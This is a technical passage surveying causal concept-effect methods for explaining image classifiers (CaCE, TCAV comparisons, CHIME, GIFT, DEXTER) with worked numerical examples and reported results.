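Each C is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The function h determines which concepts occur together, g turns them into an image I, and the two ε terms supply random variation. The classifier f then computes its output f(I), so a concept can affect the output only through the image. Nobody knows h and g for real street photographs, but anyone with black-box access can run f.

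The correlation between cars and bicycles arises in h, for instance because busy streets contain both. An intervention bypasses h. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets one concept to a chosen value whatever would otherwise have determined it. With do(car = 0), every picture comes out without cars, while bicycles, road and light stay as they would have been. The causal concept effect, CaCE, is the difference between two such averages:

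CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

Here E stands for the average over pictures. Goyal and colleagues compare it with ConExp, which has the same formula without the do-operator:

ConExp(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0]

ConExp compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen to lack it. In the invented tram archive, traffic lights have a ConExp of 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51 for the "tram" score, but their CaCE is 0.

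A contribution score applies the same subtraction to one picture and one removal. The average contribution score over all pictures that contain the concept can differ from the CaCE, which also covers pictures without the concept and includes the effect of adding it. For example, a classifier may give trams under overhead wires such a high "tram" score that removing the wires changes it little, while adding wires above a bus raises the bus's "tram" score a lot. Statisticians call the narrower average the effect on the treated.

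In other fields, researchers often estimate causal effects without intervening, by comparing cases that match on every confounder. Goyal and colleagues consider this unworkable for natural images because nobody can list everything that links a concept to the rest of a picture. The concepts produce the pixels, so matching on the pixels does not help either, and the remaining option is to change the images.

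### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues used one artificial dataset in which the concept is easy to change. Each image contains a single bar, whose orientation (horizontal or vertical) is the class and whose colour (red or green) is the concept. They recoloured each bar, left everything else the same and compared the classifier's outputs for the two versions. The average difference is the exact causal concept effect (CaCE).

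A network trained on balanced data, with as many red as green bars in each class, ignored colour, and both CaCE and TCAV gave colour a score of zero. In a second test, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so the CaCE remained zero. But the TCAV score for colour rose to 1.0.

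Simple averages would be misleading here, as they were for the traffic lights in the tram archive. If the two classes are the same size, a perfect classifier that uses only orientation still gives "horizontal" an average score of 0.9 on red bars and 0.1 on green ones.

Goyal and colleagues think the same correlation probably caused TCAV's error. If the example pictures for "red" come from the biased data, most of them show horizontal bars, and the linear classifier can separate them from the other pictures by orientation. Moving along the resulting vector then raises the output for "horizontal", even though the vector is labelled "red".

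The network did begin to use colour when the bias was more extreme. The CaCE was 0.47 when 98% of horizontal and 2% of vertical bars were red, and 0.58 when the proportions were 99% and 1%. The corresponding TCAV scores were 0.96 and 1.00, so they hardly distinguish a network that relies on colour from one that ignores it.

### Generating the missing pictures

No program can simply flip a concept in a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues approximate the intervention with a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the picture from it. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the class and the concept as labels. The latent vector should then hold only the remaining information, such as the position and width of a bar.

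Dec-CaCE draws a random latent vector and decodes it twice, once with the concept set to present and once with it set to absent. EncDec-CaCE encodes a real picture and decodes it with the concept label flipped. Both methods then run the classifier on the two pictures and average the differences in its output over many pairs. Because EncDec-CaCE starts from real pictures, it can explain a chosen picture or group of pictures, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

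The method treats the classifier as a black box, but its autoencoder needs training pictures with concept labels. Goyal and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the classifier's training data, which an outsider may not have.

Goyal and colleagues tested both estimates on the bars and on two collections of larger images. For the first, they pasted a single object, always at the same size and place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They could add or leave out the object, so the true effect is known. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "blonde hair". The classifier had to tell women from men, and the researchers varied how often blonde hair occurred in each group. The true effect is unknown here, so they took their reference value from StarGAN, another generative model.

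| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
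| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

ConExp is too high in every row. TCAV scores are on a different scale because they measure how many pictures respond, not how strongly. Even so, they poorly reflect the size of the effect, since they never fall below 0.72, even where the effect is zero.

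Dec-CaCE stays close to the reference value throughout. EncDec-CaCE recovers only about half the effect in the most biased bars and rooms, but it almost matches the reference for faces. This is partly because Goyal and colleagues calculated that reference with the EncDec recipe, using StarGAN as the generator. Two generators trained on faces could also make the same mistakes.

The room images are easier than ordinary photographs, because the object never moves or changes size. Goyal and colleagues also chose bathrooms and showers because the two are hard to tell apart. When the scenes were easy to distinguish, the classifier learned to ignore the object and the effect was zero. How much a network relies on a context object therefore depends on how difficult the class is to recognise without it, as well as on the correlation in the training data.

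Another test used handwritten digits, with a typical colour for each of the ten. The effect is the average change in the scores of all ten classes, which is at most 0.2 because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the scores by 1. As Goyal and colleagues weakened the link between digit and colour, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, Dec-CaCE from 0.097 to 0.061, and ConExp from 0.154 to 0.118. The colour bias affected a deep network more than simpler ones, despite its greater capacity.

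Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and on the digits the estimate was 0.152. The second adds a random label, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. An autoencoder that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but they stress that passing both does not prove an estimate correct.

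### Changing one concept and nothing else

The do-operator in this model changes one concept and leaves all the others unchanged. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for mutually exclusive concepts. Adding "night" to a picture, for example, means removing "midday". Wholes and parts present the same difficulty, since removing a bird's head also removes its beak.

The generator can also break the assumption. If nearly all training pictures with bicycles also contain cars, the autoencoder may add a car when the user asks for a bicycle. The measured difference then includes the car's effect. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce confounding but probably not to eliminate it.

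A more basic difficulty arises when one concept causes another. Ageing turns hair grey, so a user measuring how age affects a classifier has to decide whether to change the hair as well. Changing it gives the total effect of age, while leaving it as it was gives only the direct effect.

Bjøru and colleagues show that a concept's direct effect depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary. If "young" is the only concept, its direct effect equals its total effect. If "grey hair" and "glasses" are added, they are held fixed, and the direct effect of "young" no longer includes the part that passes through them. If the vocabulary includes every visible sign of age, holding them all fixed leaves nothing to change, and the direct effect of "young" is zero. The classifier and the photographs are the same in all three cases. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it does not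 vary with the vocabulary.

Removing one object at a time measures only its direct effect, since the rest of the scene does not change. This limitation matters less for rails and traffic lights than for age, because removing a traffic light does not change how a tram looks. An exception is a trace such as a lamp's light on the pavement, which may remain when an inpainter removes the lamp.

### How often the prediction flips

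CaCE is an average change in the score, and the same average can come from many small changes or from a few large ones. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, ask instead how often changing a concept reverses the prediction. They define two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** P(prediction becomes negative after removing the concept | concept present, prediction positive)
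- **Sufficiency:** P(prediction becomes positive after adding the concept | concept absent, prediction negative)

Suppose the archivist has 400 pictures with rails that the classifier labels "tram". If removing the rails changes 120 of the labels, the necessity of rails is 0.30. If adding rails to 200 pictures that have no rails and no "tram" label changes 10 of the labels to "tram", the sufficiency of rails is 0.05.

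Sufficiency here refers to the effect of adding a concept to a picture, rather than keeping it and hiding everything else. Removing concepts can therefore estimate necessity in this sense, but not sufficiency.

Alipour and colleagues produce the pairs of pictures with StyleGAN2, a ready-made generative model that turns a latent vector into a realistic face. A small additional network learns to shift the vector so that a face has, for example, more make-up. Its training objective penalises a wrong value for the chosen attribute and a large distance from the original vector. Unlike the autoencoder of Goyal and colleagues, StyleGAN2 does not need the classifier's training data.

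They tested the method on 200 generated faces, using classifiers for "attractive", one of the labels in CelebA. The first classifier was a logistic regression with known coefficients, so they could check the scores against the model's actual rule. Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative coefficients, and increasing them most often removed the "attractive" label. Youth and heavy make-up had high positive coefficients, and increasing them most often added it. The scores for a deep network showed a similar pattern, but there was no known rule to check them against.

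The scores assume that the six attributes are independent, but changing one attribute often changed others, which Alipour and colleagues present as a sign of realism. If making a face balder also makes it more masculine, the necessity score for "not bald" includes part of the effect of gender. They acknowledge that their method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes, and they propose learning a causal model of the attributes to fix this.

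### Inferring a causal graph first

*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) starts with such a model and aims to estimate how strongly each concept affects a prediction after accounting for the relations between concepts. Biswas and colleagues first computed heatmaps with SmoothGrad, a method that uses the network's gradients. Crowd workers then named the objects, colours and shapes in the highlighted regions, since a region could matter for any of these. Biswas and colleagues preferred human judgement to another opaque model for this step. The 58 workers who completed the task produced 565 annotations for 275 images.

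The next step is to build a causal graph for each class, with arrows running from causes to effects. One version uses a fixed template in which an object causes its colour and shape, and all three can influence the predicted label. The other uses an algorithm that infers the direction of each arrow from statistical patterns in the annotations.

Linear regression then estimates the strength of the arrows. To estimate how "black" affects the label "dinner cutlery", the regression must adjust for the object, because a knife may influence the prediction and also bring its colour into the picture. The interventions are simulated in this fitted model, and the classifier never receives an edited picture. The approach therefore depends on the kind of adjustment that Goyal and colleagues considered unworkable, since the influence of any confounder that the workers did not name remains in the estimates.

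Biswas and colleagues tested CHIME on planted biases. They trained networks on photographs of kitchen utensils in which teaspoons mostly had a yellow background, fish slices a green one and dinner cutlery a black one. For the network Inception V3, the template version of CHIME ranked yellow third among the concepts for "teaspoon", with an effect of 0.43, but ranked green second, with 0.46. Black was second for "dinner cutlery", with 0.32. Green was not among the top five concepts for "fish slice", while blue, which the researchers had added to a few pictures as noise, was second, with 0.47.

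Other checks gave weaker results. A network should correctly classify pictures with a class's five strongest concepts more often than pictures with the class's five weakest. This held in only 37.5% to 57% of cases on average, depending on the network and the type of graph.

Biswas and colleagues also collected new pictures from the web that showed the strongest concepts of each class. Over three classes, the network ranked the expected class first for 34% to 41% of the pictures and in its top two for 68% to 74%. Random guessing would score 33% and 67% if the network had only those three classes to choose from.

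They acknowledge two likely causes of trouble, which are that only one worker annotated each image and that a linear model may not capture a highly non-linear network. The second problem affects every method that explains a simplified substitute instead of the classifier itself. DiConStruct, another causal method, presents its explanations as structural causal models of concepts. It trains a separate model to imitate the classifier, so its explanations are also only as reliable as the imitation.

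### Testing for information that other concepts lack

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, ask whether a concept carries information about the classifier's output that the other concepts do not. They do this without a substitute model or edited images. In their example, a "dog" classifier may give higher scores to pictures with sticks because dogs carry sticks, but once the tail and paws are known, the stick may add no information about the score.

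The classifier's encoder turns the picture into a vector called an embedding, and its final part computes the output from that embedding. Each concept is also a vector, which comes either from TCAV's procedure or from the text encoder of a model such as CLIP, which places words and pictures in the same space. The dot product of the embedding and the concept vector measures how much of the concept the picture contains.

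With Ŷ for the output and Z_j for the amount of concept j, they define three hypotheses of no importance:

1. **Global:** Ŷ is independent of Z_j across all pictures.
2. **Global conditional:** Ŷ is independent of Z_j given the amounts of all the other concepts.
3. **Local conditional:** for one picture, fixing concept j at its observed value does not change the distribution of outputs, given the observed values of a chosen set of other concepts.

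A stick would fail the first hypothesis but could satisfy the second. Teneggi and Sulam also prove that geometry alone cannot determine whether the first hypothesis holds. Even if a linear classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's vector, its output may depend statistically on the concept. This can happen when pictures with a lot of the concept also tend to have a lot of something the classifier uses.

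The test takes the form of a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets in each round that the hypothesis is false. Wealth changes according to

K_t = K_{t−1} · (1 + v_t · κ_t)

where v_t is the fraction of the wealth at stake and κ_t the payoff, both between −1 and 1. For the second hypothesis, each round takes the record of one picture and makes a copy in which a random value replaces the amount of "stick". The random value is one that would be plausible given the other concepts. If "stick" adds nothing, the real record and the copy follow the same distribution, and no betting strategy can make money on average.

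The test rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a permitted false-positive rate α of 5%. If half the wealth is bet each round and the payoff is always 0.4, wealth grows by 20% a round and reaches 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. Tests therefore finish sooner for concepts with stronger evidence, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by this speed. They note that statistical guarantees on the finishing times are still an open question.

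The error rate is an advantage over a bare score because it limits how often the test marks an irrelevant concept as important. However, a rejection shows dependence, not the effect of an intervention. Conditioning on the other concepts removes only the confounding that they account for, so the stick might still appear important if neither "paws" nor "tail" is on the list. The test may also miss two concepts that the classifier uses if they nearly always occur together, because neither adds much to the other.

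The method also needs the embeddings, and for the third hypothesis it has to run the final part of the classifier on new embeddings. Black-box access does not allow this. But the method never has to generate a realistic picture, and sampling plausible values for about 20 concepts is far easier than sampling 100,000 pixels.

### Letting the consequences follow

The framework that Bjøru and colleagues published in December 2025 returns to edited images and adds a causal model of the concepts. It estimates how likely the prediction is to flip if a concept changes and everything that depends on it changes too. The framework has three parts, which are the classifier, a causal model of how the concepts influence one another, and a generator that turns a set of concept values into a picture. The score is a probability of sufficiency:

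P(prediction would be ŷ′ if the concept had value z′ | this picture, prediction ŷ)

One of their examples is a portrait that a classifier labels "young". Setting "young" to 0 in the causal model makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The generator produces four older versions of the face, with grey hair, glasses, both or neither. The classifier still outputs "young" for the version with neither, but "old" for the other three. The score is therefore the probability that this person, if old, would have grey hair, glasses or both, which is 0.121 under the causal model. If the concepts were independent, the older face would keep its original hair and still have no glasses, and the score would be 0.

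The framework averages the individual scores for groups of pictures. For 1,505 test faces without grey hair that the classifier labelled "young", adding grey hair changed the label to "old" with a probability of 0.318. The figure was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses had almost no effect, at 0.002. Bjøru and colleagues suggest investigating such differences as possible biases before deploying a classifier. They also note that the generated faces with grey hair were of lower quality than the others, which may have contributed to the result.

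They then compared their scores with TCAV's on a classifier for "attractive". TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, the highest of all the concepts. In the edited pictures, adding arched eyebrows to a face labelled "not attractive" flipped the label with a probability of only 0.034 for women and 0.003 for men.

This gap arises partly because TCAV counts every shift towards the label, however small, while the framework counts only changes of label. But removing arched eyebrows flipped the label more often (with probability 0.214) than adding them did (0.085), which a stricter threshold does not explain. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that TCAV picked up correlated features. No ground truth exists for this classifier, so the comparison cannot show which method is right.

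The causal model is the hardest part to justify because data alone do not determine how one concept produces another. Grey hair, for example, could depend on age and gender in 16 ways, and Bjøru and colleagues used common sense to exclude some of them, such as one in which people are grey when young but not when old. They also used a large language model to help choose the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. They can calculate the range of scores over all causal models that fit the data and the graph. This range is only 0.121 to 0.138 for the portrait, but it may be 0 to 1 for rare combinations of concepts, so two models that fit the data equally well could give opposite explanations.

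Bjøru and colleagues warn that an explanation holds only under the assumptions used to produce it, and that readers need to know those assumptions. In their causal model, make-up changes how the nose and eyebrows look. Adding make-up to young women labelled "not attractive" flips the label with a probability of 0.410 when these changes are included and 0.353 when they are not. Someone who read 0.410 as the effect of make-up alone would overestimate that effect.

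The choice of vocabulary and training data matters in the same way. Bjøru and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator on the same photographs. If two features often occur together in those photographs and the vocabulary includes only one of them, the generator may change both, and the explanation will attribute the effect of the unnamed feature to the named one. They therefore recommend an extensive vocabulary. They also warn against choosing concepts according to what the classifier ought to use, because that could hide the behaviour an explanation should reveal.

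## Language models propose concepts and image edits test them, 2023 to 2025

Bjøru and colleagues recommend an extensive vocabulary. In the earlier work, people supplied the vocabulary by hand. From 2023 on, researchers used general-purpose models instead, first one that outlines image regions and then models that write text.

### Regions without names

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) takes its concepts from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the things in a picture without a fixed list of categories. The method scores each outlined region with a Shapley value, a game theory measure for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the class score when that region becomes visible, across all combinations of other regions that might already be visible, with each size of combination given equal total weight.

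Suppose the invented tram photograph has only two regions, the vehicle and the rails. The "tram" score is 0.01 with both hidden, 0.35 with only the vehicle visible, 0.03 with only the rails visible and 0.85 with both visible. The vehicle adds 0.34 if it appears first and 0.82 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.58. The rails add 0.02 if they appear first and 0.50 if they appear second, so their Shapley value is 0.26. The two values sum to 0.84, the difference between the score with both regions visible and the score with both hidden. Removing one region at a time would give 0.82 and 0.50, which sum to more than the whole score. If a picture contains two trams and either one is enough for a high score, Shapley values credit both trams, while single removals credit neither.

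The number of combinations doubles with every added region, so Sun and colleagues sampled 50,000 per picture. Running the classifier on these samples still took more than 24 hours per picture, so they trained a small substitute model for each picture. Like LIME, the substitute starts from a row of ones and zeros that records which regions are visible, but it turns this row into features and passes them through the classifier's own final layer. This reduced the time to about four minutes. Someone with only black-box access cannot use the final layer and would need a simpler substitute, such as a linear model.

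Sun and colleagues used the insertion score to compare the two substitutes. This score tracks the class probability as a program reveals the most important regions first. The linear model scored 78.1 on ImageNet and 74.9 on COCO, while the model that borrows the final layer scored 81.8 and 87.1. In the main comparison on ImageNet, their method scored 83.4, ahead of LIME with 76.6. Its lead on the deletion score was small (23.8 against 25.3, where lower is better). The regions outside each combination are masked, so missingness bias may affect both the Shapley values and these evaluations.

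Six graduate students also judged which of eight explanations was easiest to understand, with three students assigned to each of 200 pictures. At least two of the three agreed on 184 pictures, and they chose the SAM regions for 137 of those. This suggests that people find whole objects easier to understand than scattered patches, but the students did not judge whether the explanations were correct.

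The result depends on SAM's outlines, which Sun and colleagues found less reliable for some kinds of images. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) also uses SAM to find concepts. It hides regions with a masking scheme designed for convolutional networks, to avoid the noise that rescaled or inpainted images introduce.

SAM does not name the regions it finds, so before a user can average results over many pictures, someone has to decide which regions show the same thing, such as rails.

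### From a flipped decision to a hypothesis

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to name the concepts, but starts from the classifier's decisions. The method has four stages, and each can use whatever model suits the images.

GIFT's first stage produces counterfactual images by searching for a small, realistic change to each original that flips the classifier's decision. For scenes made up of separate objects, Zablocki and colleagues used OCTET, whose generator can add, delete and move objects, so a car may appear in a lane that was empty. For faces they used ACE, which uses a diffusion model and may add wrinkles or smooth the skin. This stage requires a differentiable classifier whose gradients the user can compute, so black-box access is not enough.

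In the second stage, a vision-language model compares each original with its counterfactual and lists the differences. For a street scene, it might report that a car has appeared in the previously clear left lane, the road is shinier and a streetlight is gone. The model sometimes lists changes that did not happen.

In the third stage, a large language model receives all the lists and the direction of each flip, from class 0 to class 1 or the reverse, but not the class names. Its task is to find factors that recur. If a red metal ball turned brown and the decision flipped, the classifier might respond to red objects, red metal objects, brown objects or brown metal objects. Other pairs can rule out some of these possibilities.

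The fourth stage tests the hypotheses, because either language model may have introduced errors. It first applies a cheap filter based on correlation. A model that answers questions about images decides whether the concept c is present in each picture, and the program computes

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

where y is the classifier's decision. H(c) is the entropy of the concept, a measure of the uncertainty about whether a picture contains it. I(c; y) is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty which disappears once the decision is known. DI is 0 for an unrelated concept and 1 if the decision reveals exactly which pictures contain the concept. For faces and street scenes, only concepts with a DI of at least 15% went on to the more expensive test.

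That test uses an image-editing model to remove the concept from pictures that contain it and add it to pictures that don't. For the experiments on faces and on simple objects, Zablocki and colleagues used 200 pictures, half from each predicted class.

### Counting the flips in both directions

Let M(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns picture x to the class of interest and 0 if it does not. The individual causal effect of a concept c is

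ICE(x) = M(x with c) − M(x without c)

One of these two pictures is the original and the other is its edited copy. The effect is 1 if the concept brings the picture into the class, −1 if it takes the picture out and 0 if the decision stays the same. CaCE, the causal concept effect from Goyal and colleagues, is then the average over all N pictures:

CaCE = (1/N) · Σ ICE(x)

M is a decision here and not a probability, so only changes of label count.

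The second measure is the probability of a necessary and sufficient cause (PNS). It estimates how often a picture belongs to the class with the concept and does not belong to it without the concept:

PNS = (1/N) · (number of pictures that leave the class when c is removed + number that enter it when c is added)

Suppose the tram archivist tests rails on 100 pictures with rails and 100 without. Removing rails takes 30 pictures out of the "tram" class and brings 4 into it. Adding rails brings 10 pictures in and takes 2 out. The PNS for "tram" is (30 + 10) / 200 = 0.20. The changes in the opposite direction give a PNS for "not tram" of (4 + 2) / 200 = 0.03. Zablocki and colleagues prove that CaCE is the difference between the two, which is 0.17 here. If CaCE and the PNS for "tram" are almost equal, nearly all the changes go in the same direction. If the PNS is clearly higher, some edits had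 the opposite effect and lowered CaCE.

PNS also combines the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Alipour and colleagues defined. If 60 of the 100 pictures with rails had the label "tram", the necessity of rails is 30/60 = 0.50. If 80 of the 100 pictures without rails lacked the label, the sufficiency of rails is 10/80 = 0.125. Weighting each probability by the share of the 200 pictures it applies to gives 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.20 again. A concept that is often necessary but rarely sufficient could have the same PNS as one that is often sufficient but rarely necessary, so an analyst who needs to distinguish them should report both probabilities.

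### Hidden rules in simple scenes

The first experiment used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with coloured objects on a plain background. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers, each to detect one hidden rule, such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". They used six rules and two kinds of network, a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer. All 12 classifiers were at least 96% accurate on validation images, so each classifier's hidden rule describes its behaviour almost completely.

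GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 of the 12 trials. Some of the candidates for two of the vision transformers show how the ranking worked.

| Hidden rule | Candidate rule | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal object | Red metal object | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Red metal object | Red object | 43.4% | 43.9% |
| Red metal object | Metal object | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Metal object | Metal object | 37.4% | 37.4% |
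| Metal object | Red metal object | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| Metal object | Rubber object | 5.6% | 6.6% |

"Red object" scores below the true rule because adding a red rubber object does not trigger the classifier. The scores are much closer for the second classifier. Every "red metal object" is also a "metal object", so the two candidates differ by only one percentage point in CaCE, or about two of the 200 pictures. The ranking was correct, but changing a few edits could have reversed it.

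The one failure was the ResNet-34 trained on "red metal object". The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but never combined them. When Zablocki and colleagues tested the combination by hand, it scored 61.6% on both measures, well above either concept alone. The fourth stage can only reject bad hypotheses from those already proposed, so it could not correct this omission.

The absolute figures need more caution than the ranking. If the edits were perfect, adding or removing the concept in the true rule would change the classifier's label for nearly every picture, and both measures would be close to 100%. The true rules scored between 24% and 72%. Much of the shortfall must come from the edits, or from mistakes about which pictures contain the concept. "Metal object" scored lowest, at 24.2% for the ResNet-34, perhaps because a scene may contain several metal objects and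 the label stays the same if the editor misses one. A concept can therefore determine almost every decision and still have a PNS of only 24%.

The experiment was also easier because the captioning model had been trained on this type of scene, and because Zablocki and colleagues left out rules involving changes of shape or size, which that model could not describe. Under these conditions, three pairs of images were usually enough for the language model to guess the rule, although the main experiment used about 100.

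### Glasses, hairlines and the left lane

The second experiment examined a classifier that labels CelebA faces as old or young. Here nobody knew the classifier's true rule. The language model proposed 27 concepts for "old", including a detailed background and a low camera angle. Six of the 27 passed the correlation filter.

| Concept tested for "old" | DI | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
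| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 61.4% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Glasses, wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% | 28.9% |

A receding hairline had the strongest correlation of any single concept, but changing it flipped few decisions. Glasses barely passed the filter but had the largest effect. Zablocki and colleagues suspect the classifier learned this from the training data, where glasses and old age occur together.

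They conclude from the generally low figures that the classifier does not depend heavily on any single attribute. That may be right, but the CLEVR results show that imperfect edits can also lower the figures. A hairline is probably harder to change convincingly than a pair of glasses, which would widen the gap between their figures.

Glasses and a receding hairline together reached 25.4%, compared with 16% and 5% separately. Zablocki and colleagues chose such combinations by hand from the concepts with a PNS of at least 5%. They tried letting a language model explore combinations on its own, using the measured effects as feedback, but their first attempts were unsatisfactory.

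The correlation filter may also discard concepts that matter, because a weakly correlated concept can still have a large effect. Grey hair had a DI of 12.3%, so the program never tested it by editing. In the age classifier that Bjøru and colleagues tested, grey hair had a much larger effect than glasses, though the two classifiers may have learned different things.

The third experiment had a planted bias. The developers of OCTET had trained a classifier to decide from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right. They had manipulated the training labels so that vehicles on the left counted as a reason for "cannot turn right". GIFT returned three strong explanations for that answer:

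- dense traffic, with a CaCE of 51% and a PNS of 53%
- dense traffic in the left lane, with 45% and 47%
- dense traffic close to the car, with 27% and 29%

The second of these is the planted bias. Finding it is a success, because the scenes are complicated and most of the changes in the counterfactual images were unrelated to it. But another concept scored higher, and the three concepts overlap. An edit that adds dense traffic will often put vehicles in the left lane, so the planted bias may account for part of the top score. The measures also cannot show that relying on the left lane is a mistake while relying on nearby traffic is sensible, so a person has to recognise that. Repeating the edits with dense traffic in the right lane would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of the side of the road from the effect of the amount of traffic.

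### Searching for words that trigger the classifier

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also starts from the classifier but uses no photographs. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The method then uses gradients to adjust a learned input to the language model, so that it fills the blanks with words whose pictures raise the score for the target class. Like GIFT's first stage, this search is impossible with black-box access. It takes about ten minutes per class.

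Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the discovered words reveal groups of pictures on which a classifier fails. In CelebA, few of the blonde people are men, and an ordinarily trained classifier for "blonde" was correct on only 47.7% of its worst group. They used the words to sort the dataset into groups and retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the groups with the highest error. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3%, compared with 90.0% when the same method used groups that people had annotated. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.7%.

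On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.5%. A competing method, LADDER, reached 92.4%. These results suggest that the words pick out relevant groups, although the accuracy also depends on the retraining method. Only the word search works without data, since the sorting and retraining use the dataset's pictures.

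DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class, captions them and asks a language model to describe the patterns and possible biases. Carnemolla and colleagues produced reports on two classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. Raters who knew about these biases gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

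A report can be convincing even if the classifier doesn't use the features it describes, because Stable Diffusion has its own biases in how it depicts people of a certain age. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for this by adding the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt for new pictures, and the classifier's response increased. This is better evidence than the ratings, but the test still uses generated pictures and does not remove a concept from a real one.

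### Who should propose the concepts

Zablocki and colleagues argue that hypotheses must start from changes that flip the classifier's decision. They support this by running the left-lane experiment with parts of GIFT removed, and by citing the OCTET study, which asked people to look for the same bias.

| Source of the hypotheses | Left-lane bias found? |
|---|---|
| People who saw pictures and the classifier's decisions | No |
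| A language model that knew only the task | No |
| A language model that read a separate caption for each picture | No |
| People who saw the counterfactual pairs | 65% of participants |
| GIFT with all four stages | Yes |

For the second row, they told the language model Qwen 2.5 that a classifier predicts whether a vehicle can turn right, and asked what biases the classifier might have. The answer lists 15 possibilities, including the weather, pedestrians, bicycle lanes and traffic lights. Some, such as the day of the week, would be hard to test on a photograph. The list does not include vehicles in the left lane, so the image edits in the fourth stage could not have revealed that bias.

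The prompt comparison in DEXTER supports the same conclusion. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 30 classes and measured how often the classifier responded. For the 15 classes with misleading features, descriptions written by ChatGPT scored 41, the bare class name 43 and the optimised prompts 63. For the 15 classes with relevant features, the scores were 79, 86 and 88. Using a language model's general knowledge thus worked no better than using the class name alone, and guidance from the classifier helped most where the classifier relied on something unexpected. The results varied greatly between classes, so the averages are rough.

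*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, an agent that proposes attributes a model might rely on, tests them with generated and edited images, and revises its conclusions. SAIA outperformed versions without the revision step. Its developers concede that the underlying language model's priors may narrow the hypotheses and lead to confirmation bias. They think this probably explains SAIA's weaker results on classifiers deliberately given demographic biases that are contrary to the usual pattern.

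Other methods ask a model to name what is visible in each picture and then remove those things one by one, as OCCAM does. The failure of Qwen 2.5 is weak evidence about how well these methods work, because Qwen saw no pictures and had to guess which bias the classifier might have. A model that lists the contents of a street scene only has to mention the cars, without guessing whether they matter to the classifier. Removing them then measures their effect.

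The row with separate captions comes closer to this approach, since the captions describe each picture. The language model compared the captions for one decision with those for the other. Its output included differences in road markings, parked cars and lighting. It also described traffic as denser in the pictures labelled "can turn right", the opposite of what the planted bias would suggest. In the same test on CLEVR, the hypotheses included the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers.

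Yet this test also leaves out the removal step. The language model had to guess the important concepts by comparing descriptions instead of passing every named object on for testing, which brings back the problem of correlation. Some of the CLEVR failures may have come from the earlier naming step. For one classifier that detects cyan objects, the hypotheses mentioned a blue sphere, possibly because the captioning model called cyan blue. A method that removes whatever the captions name could tolerate the wrong colour word as long as the mask covered the right object, but it would record the result under the wrong name.

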